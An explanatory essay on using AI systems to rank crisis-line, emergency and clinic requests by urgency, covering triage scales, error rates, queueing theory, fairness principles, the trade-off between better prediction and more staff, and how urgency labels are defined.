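# Ranking users by urgency: when AI systems should do it and how to audit them

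## What urgency triage is and what an AI system can rank

Triage is sorting people who need help by how soon they should get it. In a hospital emergency department, a nurse usually does this. Crisis lines, ambulance dispatchers and clinics with full message inboxes also have to triage, and in some of these places an AI system now does part of the work. It reads what a person has written and estimates how urgent the request is, and staff or other software use the estimate to decide who gets help first. The system a person contacts first is called the front-end, and it may answer the request itself, sort it, or pass it on.

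Suppose four texts reach a suicide crisis line within the same minute, and one counselor is free. One texter has taken an overdose. A widower writes that he has thought about dying most days since the funeral. A student can't sleep before an exam. The last message is just "hi". If the counselor works in order of arrival, the overdose may be answered last. Ranking by urgency puts it first, and few people would object. The "hi" is harder to rank because the sender could be in any condition, but the system still has to place it.

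Queues like this form on the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a US network of more than 200 crisis centers. Texts and chats generally go to a shared portal, where any available counselor in the person's state can pick them up, according to *Suicide Prevention* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. After five minutes without an answer, they go to a national backup pool. The backup centers work only in English, so people who ask for help in Spanish have no backup. Routing therefore depends on the service a person picks from a menu, their location, and how long they have gone unanswered, but not on what they have written.

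GAO found that between July 2022 and September 2025, the monthly average time to answer a text ranged from 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes, while the average for calls stayed between 31 and 39 seconds. Text conversations run longer, and some counselors handle several at once. In September 2025, the line received 460,264 calls, 119,747 texts and 92,936 chats. Demand has kept rising since. *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026), from the health policy research group KFF, reports that volume in March 2026 was 15% higher than a year earlier and nearly 50% higher than two years earlier. A 12-minute wait probably does the student little harm, but it could matter a great deal for the person who has taken an overdose.

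### Urgency and severity

Urgency is how much harm a person suffers for each further unit of waiting, and it is what matters for deciding who goes first. It differs from severity, which is how bad a person's condition is, whether or not faster help would change it.

The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), the manual for the triage scale that most US emergency departments use, rates some patients who feel well as more urgent than others in severe pain. A health worker who has just pricked a finger on a used needle may feel well and may not have caught an infection, but gets the second-highest of five ratings because preventive treatment is time-sensitive. A patient with an injured limb who reports pain of 10 out of 10 can wait if the nerves and blood vessels are intact. The nurse should still believe the pain score and treat the pain at the triage desk,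 with ice, elevation and painkillers where standing orders allow. This removes much of the harm that would otherwise grow while the patient waits.

The distinction is harder to apply to mental distress. The widower's grief may be severe, and waiting another ten minutes may change nothing, or he may attempt suicide in that time. Nobody can tell which from a single text. The Emergency Nurses Association handles this uncertainty with a rule that gives suicidal patients the second-highest rating.

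### How the Emergency Severity Index works

Two emergency physicians, Richard Wuerz and David Eitel, developed the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) in 1998. It runs from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. A triage nurse works through four decision points in a fixed order and can stop early for the sickest patients.

Decision point A is whether the patient needs a life-saving intervention immediately. Someone who has no pulse, has stopped breathing or doesn't respond is level 1. A patient in anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction that calls for epinephrine, is also level 1. Even important diagnostic tests don't count as interventions, so a brain scan for a suspected stroke does not by itself make a patient level 1. Whether the patient came by ambulance or will probably go home the same day doesn't matter either.

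At decision point B, the nurse looks for a high-risk situation, new confusion or lethargy, or severe pain or distress. Any of these can put the patient at level 2. Typical cases are chest pain that suggests a heart attack, signs of a stroke, and fever in a transplant recipient. The nurse must consider level 2 for a pain score of 7 or more but does not have to assign it, because the nurse has to weigh the patient's report against clinical observation.

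Patients who get past both points are, as far as the nurse can tell, stable. Decision point C then sorts them by how many kinds of resource they are likely to use before staff can discharge, admit or transfer them. Patients who need none are level 5, those who need one are level 4, and those who need two or more are level 3. Blood tests count once, however many the doctor orders, so a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two. Oral medicines, prescription refills and crutches don't count. For example, a person who has lost an inhaler and feels fine is level 5, a healthy teenager who needs a throat culture is level 4, and a 22-year-old with pain in the lower right abdomen, who will need blood tests, fluids and a scan, is level 3.

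The nurse considers vital signs last, at decision point D, to catch patients who are sicker than they look. In an adult, a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or blood oxygen below 92% should make the nurse reconsider the patient's level, but the nurse still decides whether to change it. One of the handbook's examples is a 28-year-old with abdominal pain whose last period was eight weeks ago. She would be level 3 based on resources, but her pulse is 120 and her blood pressure is low. She moves up to level 2 because these signs could mean internal bleeding from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy. Another woman with abdominal pain has a pulse of 102 but otherwise normal readings, and she stays at level 3.

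Levels 3 to 5 of the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) mostly measure expected work, which is only loosely related to urgency, so a model that learns to predict ESI levels will learn a mix of the two. The levels are also coarse. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California and found that nurses had put 61% of them at level 3 and only 0.6% at level 1. Because most patients share a level, the rating doesn't determine which of them is seen first.

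Unlike the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales, the ESI also sets no target time for seeing a doctor. It describes the patient, and the department decides how soon a doctor sees them. Nurses have sometimes found it hard to keep the two separate. The ESI Triage Research Team (2004) described a high-risk patient as one "you would put in your last open bed", which invites the nurse to think about beds. The Emergency Nurses Association has since dropped two questions from decision point B, after finding that nurses in crowded departments were rating patients by the space available. A level 2 patient remains level 2 even if they have to wait. An AI system's urgency scores should likewise not depend on how busy the service is, because if they fall whenever it is busy, nobody can tell from them how much need is going unmet.

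### Two kinds of error, and how to count them

Undertriage means rating someone as less urgent than they are, and overtriage means rating them as more urgent. Sax and colleagues judged about a third of the ratings in their data to be too low or too high, and they link undertriage to delayed care and higher mortality. The harm from overtriage is less obvious because it falls on somebody else, who waits longer, while the person with the inflated rating may be seen sooner.

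Many AI systems flag requests as urgent. Evaluating these flags involves four numbers. Sensitivity is the share of urgent people the system flags. Specificity is the share of non-urgent people it leaves unflagged. The base rate is the share of all requests that are urgent, and positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are urgent.

The last of these often surprises people. At the hospitals that Sax and colleagues studied, 1.3% of emergency visits ended in intensive care. Suppose we count those visits as urgent and apply a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity to 10,000 emergency visits.

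| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 117 | 13 | 130 |
| Not urgent | 987 | 8,883 | 9,870 |
| Total | 1,104 | 8,896 | 10,000 |

The system flags 117 of the 130 urgent patients and undertriages the other 13. It also flags 987 patients who are not urgent, roughly eight for every urgent patient it flags, so its positive predictive value is about 11% (117 of 1,104).

If urgent cases include everyone the hospital admitted to any ward, which was 12.3% of visits, the positive predictive value rises to 56% at the same sensitivity and specificity. If only one request in a thousand is urgent, which is plausible for a general chatbot, it falls below 1%. When a developer reports only sensitivity and specificity, a service therefore has to supply its own base rate to calculate the positive predictive value, which is what it most needs to know about its future workload.

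That base rate depends on what counts as urgent. Admission to intensive care is a convenient stand-in for urgency because hospitals record it, but it misses cases like a patient with anaphylaxis, who needs treatment within minutes and may be home by evening.

### What is scarce when a model answers first

Unlike an emergency department, which rations beds and staff, a chatbot can answer everyone at once, so users don't have to wait their turn. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026). In January, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* put the figure at over 230 million.

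These are the company's own counts, but outside evidence also points to heavy use. In a poll published in March, KFF (2026) found that 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year, including 16% who had asked about mental health. Another KFF (2026) poll found that by June, 29% were using AI for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years before. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analyzed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from a panel of US volunteers and found that one in ten was mainly about health. The share peaked at about one in eight around 5 and 6 a.m., when most clinics are closed.

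An AI system can rank users for access to help beyond the model they are talking to. Usually that help is human attention, such as a counselor's next conversation or a nurse's reading of a clinic's inbox. It can also be an appointment this week instead of next month, an ambulance, or a costlier model. In July 2026, OpenAI gave paying users its strongest health model at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, while people on the free plan got GPT-5.5 Instant. A company could instead send the most worrying conversations to its stronger model, which would be triage of computing power.

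The consequences of a mistake differ in each case. A clinic can often move an appointment when it learns more, and a company can buy more computing power. An ambulance sent to the wrong address is unavailable to the next caller for a while. When a chatbot's users aren't competing for a scarce resource, there is no queue to rank, but the chatbot can still do harm by giving bad advice.

### Ordering, advising and escalating

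People use "triage" for three different acts. Ordering a queue means deciding whom the service helps next, as software does at Crisis Text Line, a US charity separate from 988. Giving care advice means telling a person what help to seek and how soon. Escalating means handing the case to a human or an emergency service. In the example of the four texts, a system could move the overdose to the top of the counselor's screen, reply with advice to call an ambulance, alert a supervisor who calls one, or do all three at once.

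Consumer chatbots mostly give care advice. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, lists diagnosing themselves among the reasons people use chatbots and reports that nearly all users call the information helpful. Those answers measure satisfaction, and a person who got reassuring but wrong advice might well give the same answer.

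*CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tests whether a chatbot tells a person the right thing to do next. It allows four answers: give more information, look after yourself, see a clinician without hurry, or get urgent care. In the opening example, a user writes only that they feel dizzy. ChatGPT replied with instructions to sit down and sip water, then a long list of symptoms that would warrant a call to 911, then possible causes, and finally some questions. Hua and colleagues argue that it should have asked the questions with a brief safety warning, and that a dizzy person would struggle to find them in the reply. A defender of the reply could say that the emergency list protects the rare user who is having a stroke and never writes back. This disagreement is about how to advise one person and doesn't involve ranking users in a queue.

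In ordering, each person's place depends on who else is waiting, and moving one person up pushes others down. Advice should not depend on the number of people waiting. A dizzy person should get the same advice whether ten others are dizzy or ten thousand, although needless advice to seek urgent care does add to the crowd at the emergency department. Escalation depends on a threshold, and crossing it can lead to events that the person didn't ask for, such as a call from crisis-line staff to the emergency services. A false alarm in a queue may delay the next person by a few minutes, while one that goes straight to a dispatcher can send an ambulance to somebody who was never in danger. A service that uses a single urgency score for ordering, advice and escalation therefore needs to set a separate cutoff for escalation and check each act against its own record of errors.

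## Deciding whether to rank people by urgency at all

Ranking by urgency shortens the wait for some people and lengthens it for others. It doesn't make a counselor's conversations any quicker, so total waiting time stays much the same. Before building or buying a ranking system, a service should work out how much waiting time the system would shift between people, and who would wait longer.

### A worked example

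Suppose one counselor staffs a text line. An average of 5.4 people an hour ask for help and the counselor can help 6 an hour, so conversations average 10 minutes and the counselor is busy 90% of the time. One person in ten is urgent. To keep the mathematics simple, assume that people arrive at random (a Poisson process) and that conversation lengths follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few very long). Assume also that urgent conversations take no longer than others, that the counselor never breaks one off, and that nobody gives up waiting. A queue forms even though the counselor can help more people than arrive on average, because people arrive in bunches and the counselor can't use quiet minutes to help people who haven't arrived yet.

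Call the load ρ. Here it is 5.4/6, or 0.9. A newcomer first has to wait for any conversation already in progress, which takes W₀ = ρ × 10 = 9 minutes on average. If the counselor works in order of arrival, the mean wait is

W = W₀ / (1 − ρ) = 9 / 0.1 = 90 minutes.

With priority classes, a newcomer waits for the conversation in progress, for everyone of the same or higher class who is already in line, and for anyone of a higher class who turns up in the meantime. Odoni (2006), in *Queueing Systems*, a set of MIT lectures, adds these up to get the mean wait for class k:

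Wₖ = W₀ / [(1 − aₖ₋₁)(1 − aₖ)],

where aₖ is the load from class k and all the classes above it, and a₀ is zero. If triage is perfect, urgent people make up a load of 0.09 and wait 9/0.91, or about 10 minutes. Everyone else waits 9/(0.91 × 0.1), or about 99 minutes.

If the system has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, then in every 100 people it flags 8 of the 10 who are urgent and 9 of the 90 who are not. The load from flagged people is therefore 0.17 × 0.9 = 0.153. They wait 9/(1 − 0.153), or 10.6 minutes, and unflagged people wait ten times as long, 106 minutes.

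| Order of service | Mean wait, urgent | Mean wait, not urgent | Mean wait, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 90 min | 90 min | 90 min |
| Perfect triage | 10 min | 99 min | 90 min |
| 80% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 30 min | 97 min | 90 min |

The 30 minutes in the last row is an average. Four in five urgent people are flagged and wait about 11 minutes, while the rest are missed and wait about 106, which is 16 minutes longer than with no triage. The missed people account for 21 of the 30 minutes. False flags harm urgent people much less, adding less than a minute to each flagged person's wait. A service this busy should therefore focus first on sensitivity.

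### The conservation law

The last column of the table is constant because of a theorem. Kleinrock (1965), in *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines*, proved that the sum of each group's load times its mean wait is the same whatever the order of service. According to Technion lecture notes, this holds for a single server that never sits idle while someone is waiting and never interrupts a job. The sum is then ρW₀/(1 − ρ), which is 81 for all three rows of the example.

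*On Kleinrock's Theorem* (Dijkstra, 1982) gives a short proof that if you multiply each person's wait by the length of their own conversation and add up the results, the total is the same in any order. When two people whom the counselor sees one after the other swap places, the one who now goes second waits longer by the length of the other's conversation, and the one who now goes first waits less by the length of the other's. Once each change is multiplied by that person's own conversation length, both equal the product of the two lengths, so the gain and the loss cancel. A series of such swaps can turn any order into any other, so the total never changes.

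The law has some limits that matter in practice. Dijkstra also showed that it can fail with two servers when jobs differ in length. Even with one server, a service can cut the average wait by taking short conversations first, as Odoni notes, but it is then ranking people by how quickly it can deal with them. If more people arrive than the counselor can help, the average wait grows without limit. At 7 arrivals an hour, Odoni's formulas give a wait of about 11 minutes for urgent users under perfect triage, while the line of everyone else grows until people leave, so the ranking decides who gets no help.

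*Strategic Queues with Priority Classes* (D'Andrea and Scarsini, 2026) models a queue in which people can see who is ahead of them and can leave. High-priority people who have joined never have a reason to leave, because no later arrival can overtake them. Low-priority people may have one, because every high-priority arrival pushes them back. This is a serious problem for a crisis line, because an urgent person whom the system missed is ranked low-priority. If that person gives up, the service's average wait may even improve.

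Full hospitals can turn people away, and patients can get worse while they wait. *Waiting time analysis in a finite-capacity multi-server systems with dynamic priorities* (Khokhar, O'Reilly and Turner, 2026) models a hospital with 80 beds and 20 waiting places, using Australian hospital data. When complex patients have strict priority, they wait 53 minutes on average and other patients wait 10 hours. If the hospital moves other patients into the priority group when they deteriorate, which happens after 8 hours on average in the model, their average wait falls to 7.6 hours and the complex patients' wait does not change.

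Khokhar and colleagues conclude that re-rating people can let both groups gain from what would otherwise be a zero-sum trade. But part of that gain goes to patients who got a bed sooner because they got sicker. Stronger priority also kept the hospital full more often, so the hospital redirected more new arrivals. The team could not check the predicted waits against real ones because the hospital's records didn't include waits by place in the queue.

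### Who should go first

Queueing theory can predict how long each group will wait, but it can't determine who should. In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, a paper about goods such as organs and vaccines, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) sort eight simple principles into four categories: treating people equally, favoring the worst-off, maximizing total benefit, and promoting or rewarding social usefulness. They conclude that no single principle covers everything that matters morally, so a defensible system must combine several. Social usefulness matters little for most help lines, but the other three categories are the basis for the main positions on who should go first.

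One position is that the people in greatest need should go first. Dominique-Jean Larrey, a French army surgeon of the 1790s, wrote that "we would always start with the most dangerously wounded", whatever their rank. Basu (2026) similarly argues in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* that sorting is legitimate only to the extent that it tracks need. The best argument for the rule is that a person in a terrible condition has a stronger claim to other people's help than a person in a mild one, even when helping the worse-off person achieves less. The rule also prevents money and status from determining who goes first.

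How much someone needs help can differ from how much they benefit from getting it quickly. Larrey's patients had great need and also benefited from speed. Basu reports that amputating at once, instead of after a week, cut mortality from over 90% to under 25%. Someone whose severe grief will be the same in an hour also has great need, but putting them ahead of a health worker who needs preventive treatment after a needle injury harms the health worker without helping the grieving person.

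The alternative is to rank by urgency in the strict sense, putting first whoever gains most from faster help. The best argument for it is that it prevents the most harm. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares the two approaches in a simulation, where allocating care by expected benefit produced 18–25% more total benefit than giving it to patients above a risk threshold. The advantage grew as capacity became scarcer. A policy that maximizes benefit will do well when results are measured by benefit, so the only new information is the size of the gap, which depends on the simulated patients.

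Critics of this view worry about people for whom medicine can do little. If "benefit" means years of life, someone with a disability or a poor prognosis could always rank below others. A service can avoid much of this by counting only the harm that waiting does in the present episode. A dying patient in pain then ranks high, because waiting prolongs the pain. Benefit is still harder to estimate than risk, because the service has to know what would have happened with slower help.

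Critics of first come, first served underrate it. Anyone can understand it and check it. It needs no personal information, doesn't reward exaggeration, and keeps waits fairly even, so nobody waits for hours while later arrivals go ahead. Critics usually object that arrival order isn't neutral either, because it favors people who hear about a service early, have a phone handy, or can take time off work to stand in line. A stronger objection is that it treats a ten-minute wait as equally serious for a student about to take an exam and for someone who has just overdosed.

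A lottery removes the advantage of arriving early. Odoni notes that it has the same mean wait as arrival order. Individual waits vary more, however, and an unlucky person can lose many draws in a row. *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (Sharadin, 2016) describes the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. On this view, when several people claim one indivisible good, a weighted lottery can replace proportional shares with proportional chances, so someone with a claim twice as strong gets twice the chance.

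Applied literally to a crisis line, this lottery gives an uncomfortable result. If the overdose creates a claim twenty times as strong as the student's, the student should still go first about once in 21 draws. A defender of Broome can answer that fairness is one consideration among several. In passages that *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes, Broome holds that giving equal amounts to people with equal claims is perfectly fair even if the amount is zero. Fairness in this sense gives a service no reason to save anybody, so the reason to save the person who has overdosed must come from some other consideration, which can outweigh the fairness of holding a lottery.

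Other philosophers object that nobody could calculate the weights. Queues also differ from organ allocation because only one person can receive a given kidney, while everyone in a queue that keeps moving eventually gets help and only the timing differs. A service can therefore share out waiting in rough proportion to people's claims without a lottery.

The hospital model can simulate offering each free bed to one group or the other with fixed odds, which gives some idea of how much longer people would wait under a weighted lottery. When Khokhar and colleagues replaced strict priority with even odds, and let deteriorating patients change group, the complex patients' average wait rose from 53 minutes to 2.4 hours. The other patients' average wait also rose, from 7.6 hours to 8.2, because many of them deteriorated and moved into the priority group.

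Ranking people by how much waiting would harm them is easiest to defend when the differences are large and the system can detect them, as with the overdose and the exam. When the system can't tell which of two people would be harmed more, it has no reason to put either first, and arrival order is a fair way to decide.

### Objections to inferring urgency

One objection to having an AI system rank people by urgency is that they may not have agreed to it. Someone who texts a crisis line may assume that a person will read the message first, whereas a patient at a triage desk knows that the nurse is assessing them. The objection is strong when the system draws on things people wrote for another purpose, such as old chats, or when the score later reaches an insurer. It is weaker when the system reads only the request itself, because people who ask for help are inviting the reader to work out what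 they need, as a human reader would.

Asking permission first is difficult because a person in crisis may not read a consent notice, and the service still has to put those who refuse somewhere in the queue. If the text line in the example treated them as unflagged, they would wait 106 minutes instead of 90, which would penalize them for refusing. To make refusal a real option, the service would have to place them roughly where they would have been in order of arrival.

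A second objection is that people get passed over without knowing it. People in a waiting room can see others go in ahead of them and ask why, but someone who waits 106 minutes on a text line could easily assume it's a busy night. Basu describes patients who wait "unseen in an inbox" because of software's first estimate. People whose urgency the system missed are best placed to correct the mistake, but they have no reason to try. A service can tell everyone that it ranks requests and ask them to write again if anything changes. Telling people they are low priority is riskier, because it may persuade someone whose urgency was missed to leave.

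The third objection is that managers may find it easier to save money by leaving posts unfilled once the most urgent people are getting quick answers. Suppose the text line introduces the imperfect triage system and then lets capacity fall 7%, from 6 conversations an hour to 5.6. The mean urgent wait climbs from 30 minutes to 79, most of the way back to its level before triage, and everyone else waits more than five hours, far longer than before the cut.

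### Better prediction or more staff

If the text line could handle 7 conversations an hour instead of 6, everyone would wait 29 minutes on average without triage. At 6 an hour, the imperfect triage system gives urgent people the same average wait, but the others wait 97 minutes. Improving that system's sensitivity from 80% to 95% would cut the urgent wait to 16 minutes but would not shorten the wait for others. Combining the extra capacity with the original system would cut the average wait to 13 minutes for urgent people and 31 for the rest.

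Several researchers have studied this choice for programs that give a scarce good to part of a population. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2023) defines the prediction-access ratio as the welfare gain from a small expansion of access divided by the welfare gain from a small improvement in prediction. In a standard linear model, the ratio is γ/α, where γ² is the share of the variation in benefit that the predictor explains and α is the share of people the program can serve. If the predictor explains 9% of the variation and the program can serve 5% of people, the ratio is 0.3/0.05, or 6. Expanding access is then the better investment unless its marginal cost is more than six times that of improving prediction. Perdomo limits the result to goods that help most of the people who get them, and to planners who know their costs.

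In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) study how many of the people in most need a program finds. They call prediction a "first and last-mile effort" because improving it matters most when a program can predict almost nothing or can already predict almost perfectly. Most programs fall in between, where adding capacity usually helps more. They tested this on records of 274,515 German jobseekers, with a model that explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed. Offices that looked closely at the 10% with the highest predicted risk would find 28% of those heading for long-term unemployment, and offices that looked at 25% would find 56%. A decision tree that fits on a sheet of paper did only 1–8% worse than the complex model.

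A later paper, *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026), makes the conclusion less general. It simulates cash transfers in Ethiopia, where surveying a household costs $13 and a transfer is $100. If the aim is to reach as many poor households as possible, a typical program, with data on 20% of households and money for transfers to 5%, already divides its budget well between data and transfers. If help to the very poorest counts for more, the same program should spend more on data and less on transfers. The best budget changed with the measure of success, although both measures favored the poor. For a crisis line, answering as many urgent people as possible within ten minutes could likewise require a different budget from minimizing the total harm from waiting.

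These models describe choosing recipients from a population, and none includes a queue. The 2025 paper treats a false alarm as harmless, but in a queue it makes somebody else wait. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, 2024) includes that delay and sets staffing and triage together. Extra capacity also shortens waits more when a queue is busier, an effect the static models leave out. A service near its limit should therefore price another shift before it pays for a better prediction model. If it can't hire at a price it can afford, which is fairly common, ranking may be the only improvement available.

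### When ranking pays, and when to decline it

For the worked queue, one formula covers most of what a service needs to know. Let W be the mean wait in order of arrival, s the sensitivity, and φ the share of all people whom the system flags. Then

mean urgent wait = W(1 − ρs) / (1 − ρφ).

Ranking shortens the average urgent wait whenever s is larger than φ, meaning that the system flags urgent people more often than people in general. How much it shortens it depends heavily on load. With the same 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity:

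| Load | First come, first served | Urgent, with triage | Missed urgent people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 min | 7 min | 11 min |
| 75% | 30 min | 14 min | 34 min |
| 90% | 90 min | 30 min | 106 min |
| 95% | 190 min | 54 min | 227 min |

Hospital data show the same pattern. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) studied software that moves chest scans with a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, to the front of the radiologists' queue. At one US academic hospital, the mean time to a first report on scans that did show a clot fell from 69 to 47 minutes in working hours. On nights, weekends and holidays it fell from 45 to 42 minutes, which could easily be chance. The study compared times before and after the software was introduced, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed. But a queueing model with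 three radiologists predicted reductions close to those observed: 30 minutes in working hours and 2 minutes at other times. With a fourth radiologist on duty in working hours, the predicted reduction was close to zero.

Patients with other conditions were in the same queue. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) extends the queueing model to several detectors at once and finds that waits can fall for patients whose condition has a detector. The conservation law implies that other patients then wait longer, and these may include people with an equally urgent condition that no company has built a detector for.

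How much urgency varies between people matters as much as load. In the worked example, imperfect triage shifts about 600 minutes of waiting per 100 people from the urgent to everyone else. The net benefit is therefore 600 times the difference in harm per minute between the two groups. If a minute of waiting harms an urgent person twenty times as much as it harms the others, the gain is large. If everyone's need is about equally pressing, as it may be in a clinic inbox full of prescription renewals, shifting the wait does little or no good.

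The harm from each extra minute also depends on how long people are already waiting. A ten-minute delay matters after an overdose. If a clinic answers every message by the evening and nobody would come to harm within a day, ranking can't help. When waits are long, a low-priority person may be fine for two hours but in danger after ten hours, so a service that ranks people has to monitor those at the bottom of its queue.

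When the flags are unreliable, checking people briefly before giving them priority can look attractive. *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* (2026) shows why. If someone needs a scarce resource with probability q, giving it to them directly wastes it with probability 1 − q, so at the margin one check is worth 1 − q direct allocations. If a check takes 30 seconds and a conversation takes ten minutes, the check takes a twentieth of the time, so it is worthwhile for anyone whose probability of being urgent is below 95%.

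But in a busy queue, the check also makes people wait longer. If the counselor on the text line spent an extra 30 seconds on every person, the mean wait would rise from 90 minutes to almost three hours. Checking only the flagged people would raise it to about 98 minutes. Software has an advantage here because it can read every message without taking the counselor's time.

A service should decline to rank when people rarely wait, when their needs are similar, or when a modest amount of extra staff would make everyone's wait short enough to do no harm. It should also decline when it can't estimate how many urgent people the system misses. In the worked queue, those people are worse off than they would be without ranking, and an average wait that falls from 90 minutes to 30 doesn't show this. If the staff never reach the bottom of the queue, a missed person gets no answer at all, rather than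 one after 106 minutes. Until the service can eventually read every message, giving someone a low rating amounts to refusing them help, and it needs evidence that would justify doing so.

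## Defining urgency and estimating it from what people write

The first design decision is who counts as urgent, because a service can't count the urgent people its system misses until it has decided this. Somebody then has to label each past request in the data, for example as "urgent" or "level 3". The system learns to reproduce these labels, and the service measures the system's errors against them. If the labels don't take pain into account, the system probably won't either, and testing it against the same labels won't reveal the fault.

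### Four kinds of label

Hospitals can label a past visit by what the patient needed soon after arriving, such as a breathing tube, a transfusion or a bed in intensive care. Sax and colleagues used records of this kind to decide which of the nurses' ratings were wrong. The labels are easy to produce and don't depend on anyone's first impression. But under these labels, a patient with a kidney stone who arrives in agony and goes home after painkillers looks much like someone who needed little care. People who left before anyone saw them have no interventions on record, and a developer who doesn't account for this will count them as not urgent.

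Hospital records also reflect local habits. Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* that admission often depends on a hospital's own practices. They gave GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, notes on pairs of children and had it pick the more urgent child. When they counted the admitted child as more urgent, the original triage ratings were right for 91% of pairs and the model for 85%. When they instead used time in intensive care or death within 30 days, the model did at least as well as the triage ratings.

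Crisis lines usually rely on the counselor's judgment. Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning*, studied 3,309 chats about suicide on Sahar, an Israeli service. They labeled 312 as imminent risk because the volunteer and a supervisor had decided to bring in the police or the child protection bureau. When psychologists reread a sample of 600 chats, their agreement with the volunteers was 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This kind of label captures distress that is missing from hospital records. But it is based on a whole conversation, 37 minutes on average, so someone who logs off before mentioning a plan is not labeled as an imminent risk. A triage system may also see only the first message.

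Operators on Lebanon's national suicide prevention line record answers to five questions, which range from a wish to be dead to a specific plan. Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, started with 987 transcripts and could use 383. Many had no matching record, and for others the operator had not recorded the answer needed to label the call. The team included only calls of five to ten minutes, which leaves out people who hung up quickly. The share of calls labelled positive was 52% when a wish to die or general suicidal thoughts counted as risk, but 30% when the definition required a method, an intention or a plan.

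A clinic can also infer a message's urgency from the advice in an expert's reply. If a doctor told the patient to go to the emergency department, the message was urgent. Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, built most of their dataset this way. Replies are plentiful because clinicians write them anyway, but "I can see you tomorrow" may reflect the doctor's availability as much as the patient's condition. Gatto and colleagues also removed messages whose replies were unclear or recommended supportive care, such as physical therapy or non-urgent mental health sessions, and they told the models that health anxiety is not medically urgent. Both choices are defensible for a medical inbox, but they would make the labels unsuitable for a service that people contact because they are distressed.

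The last option is to show experts two cases and have them choose who should go first. This comes closest to the decision a queue requires, but it takes many comparisons, because 30 messages make 435 pairs. Gatto and colleagues got a second opinion on only 20 pairs, and the two experts agreed on 17. Gatto and colleagues also did not allow ties, so even two equally urgent patients were put in order.

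Past unequal treatment can bias all of these labels. If doctors ordered fewer scans for one group of patients with the same symptoms, the records show less need in that group. Clinicians' replies and comparisons reflect their habits. Narang and colleagues note that triage staff tend to rate young children too high and older ones too low. GPT-5-mini favored the younger child even more than the staff's ratings did, so a test against those ratings may understate its bias.

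### Predicting harm from delay

A model that predicts bad outcomes does not necessarily predict urgency. A man with terminal cancer who comes in with mild nausea may well die within 30 days, whether a doctor sees him now or in an hour. A teenager with a twisted testicle will almost certainly live, but may lose the testicle if surgery comes a few hours late. A model trained to predict 30-day mortality would rank the man first, even though the teenager needs care sooner.

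The quantity a queue needs is

harm from waiting = P(bad outcome if the person waits) − P(bad outcome if helped at once).

Nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without a delay, so developers predict one of the two instead. Fernández-Loría, Hou and Loría (2022), in *When Do Experiments Improve Treatment Prioritization?*, analyze when that works. In their model, an outcome happens when a person's underlying tendency plus some luck crosses a threshold. Suppose delay increases everyone's tendency toward a bad outcome by the same amount. With the increase they use as an illustration, delay raises a 5% risk to 8%, a 50% risk to 62% and a 95% risk to 97%. So someone whose outcome is nearly certain either way gains little from going first.

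If nearly everyone's risk is well below 50%, as in most clinic inboxes, people at higher risk also lose more by waiting, so risk is a reasonable stand-in for urgency. This holds only if delay affects everyone about equally, and the two patients above show that it can affect people very differently. An experiment could measure these differences, but no service can ethically pick people at random to wait with a possible heart attack. A service could instead compare similar patients who arrived on busy and quiet shifts, though those patients may differ in other ways.

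An easier remedy is to train on labels that are plentiful and test on a smaller set that takes more work to collect. A clinic could train on thousands of past replies, then have nurses compare a few hundred pairs of messages, including some from people who gave up waiting. The nurses should judge whom another hour's wait would harm more, because asking them who is sicker would produce labels for severity instead of urgency.

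### Keyword lists, classifiers and category prompts

The simplest way to estimate urgency is for staff to list phrases such as "kill myself" and have software flag any message that contains one. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, tested a list on 102,471 messages to a US telehealth company. They report that it caught 99.3% of crisis messages, although the counts in their table imply 95%. About one in 18 flagged messages was a real crisis. The phrases the list missed included "tired of being alive" and "not exist".

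Keyword lists do worse when danger takes many forms. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on 2,000 texts from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. Three physicians read each text and found 165 hazards, from substance use to problems in pregnancy. Keyword and pattern rules caught 10 of them. Lists can also fail to separate people by urgency. *FAIIR* (2024) describes a youth helpline that uses an algorithm owned by Crisis Text Line. The algorithm raises the priority of a first message if it contains any of 56 English or 73 French words. It put 87% of conversations at medium risk and almost all the rest at high risk.

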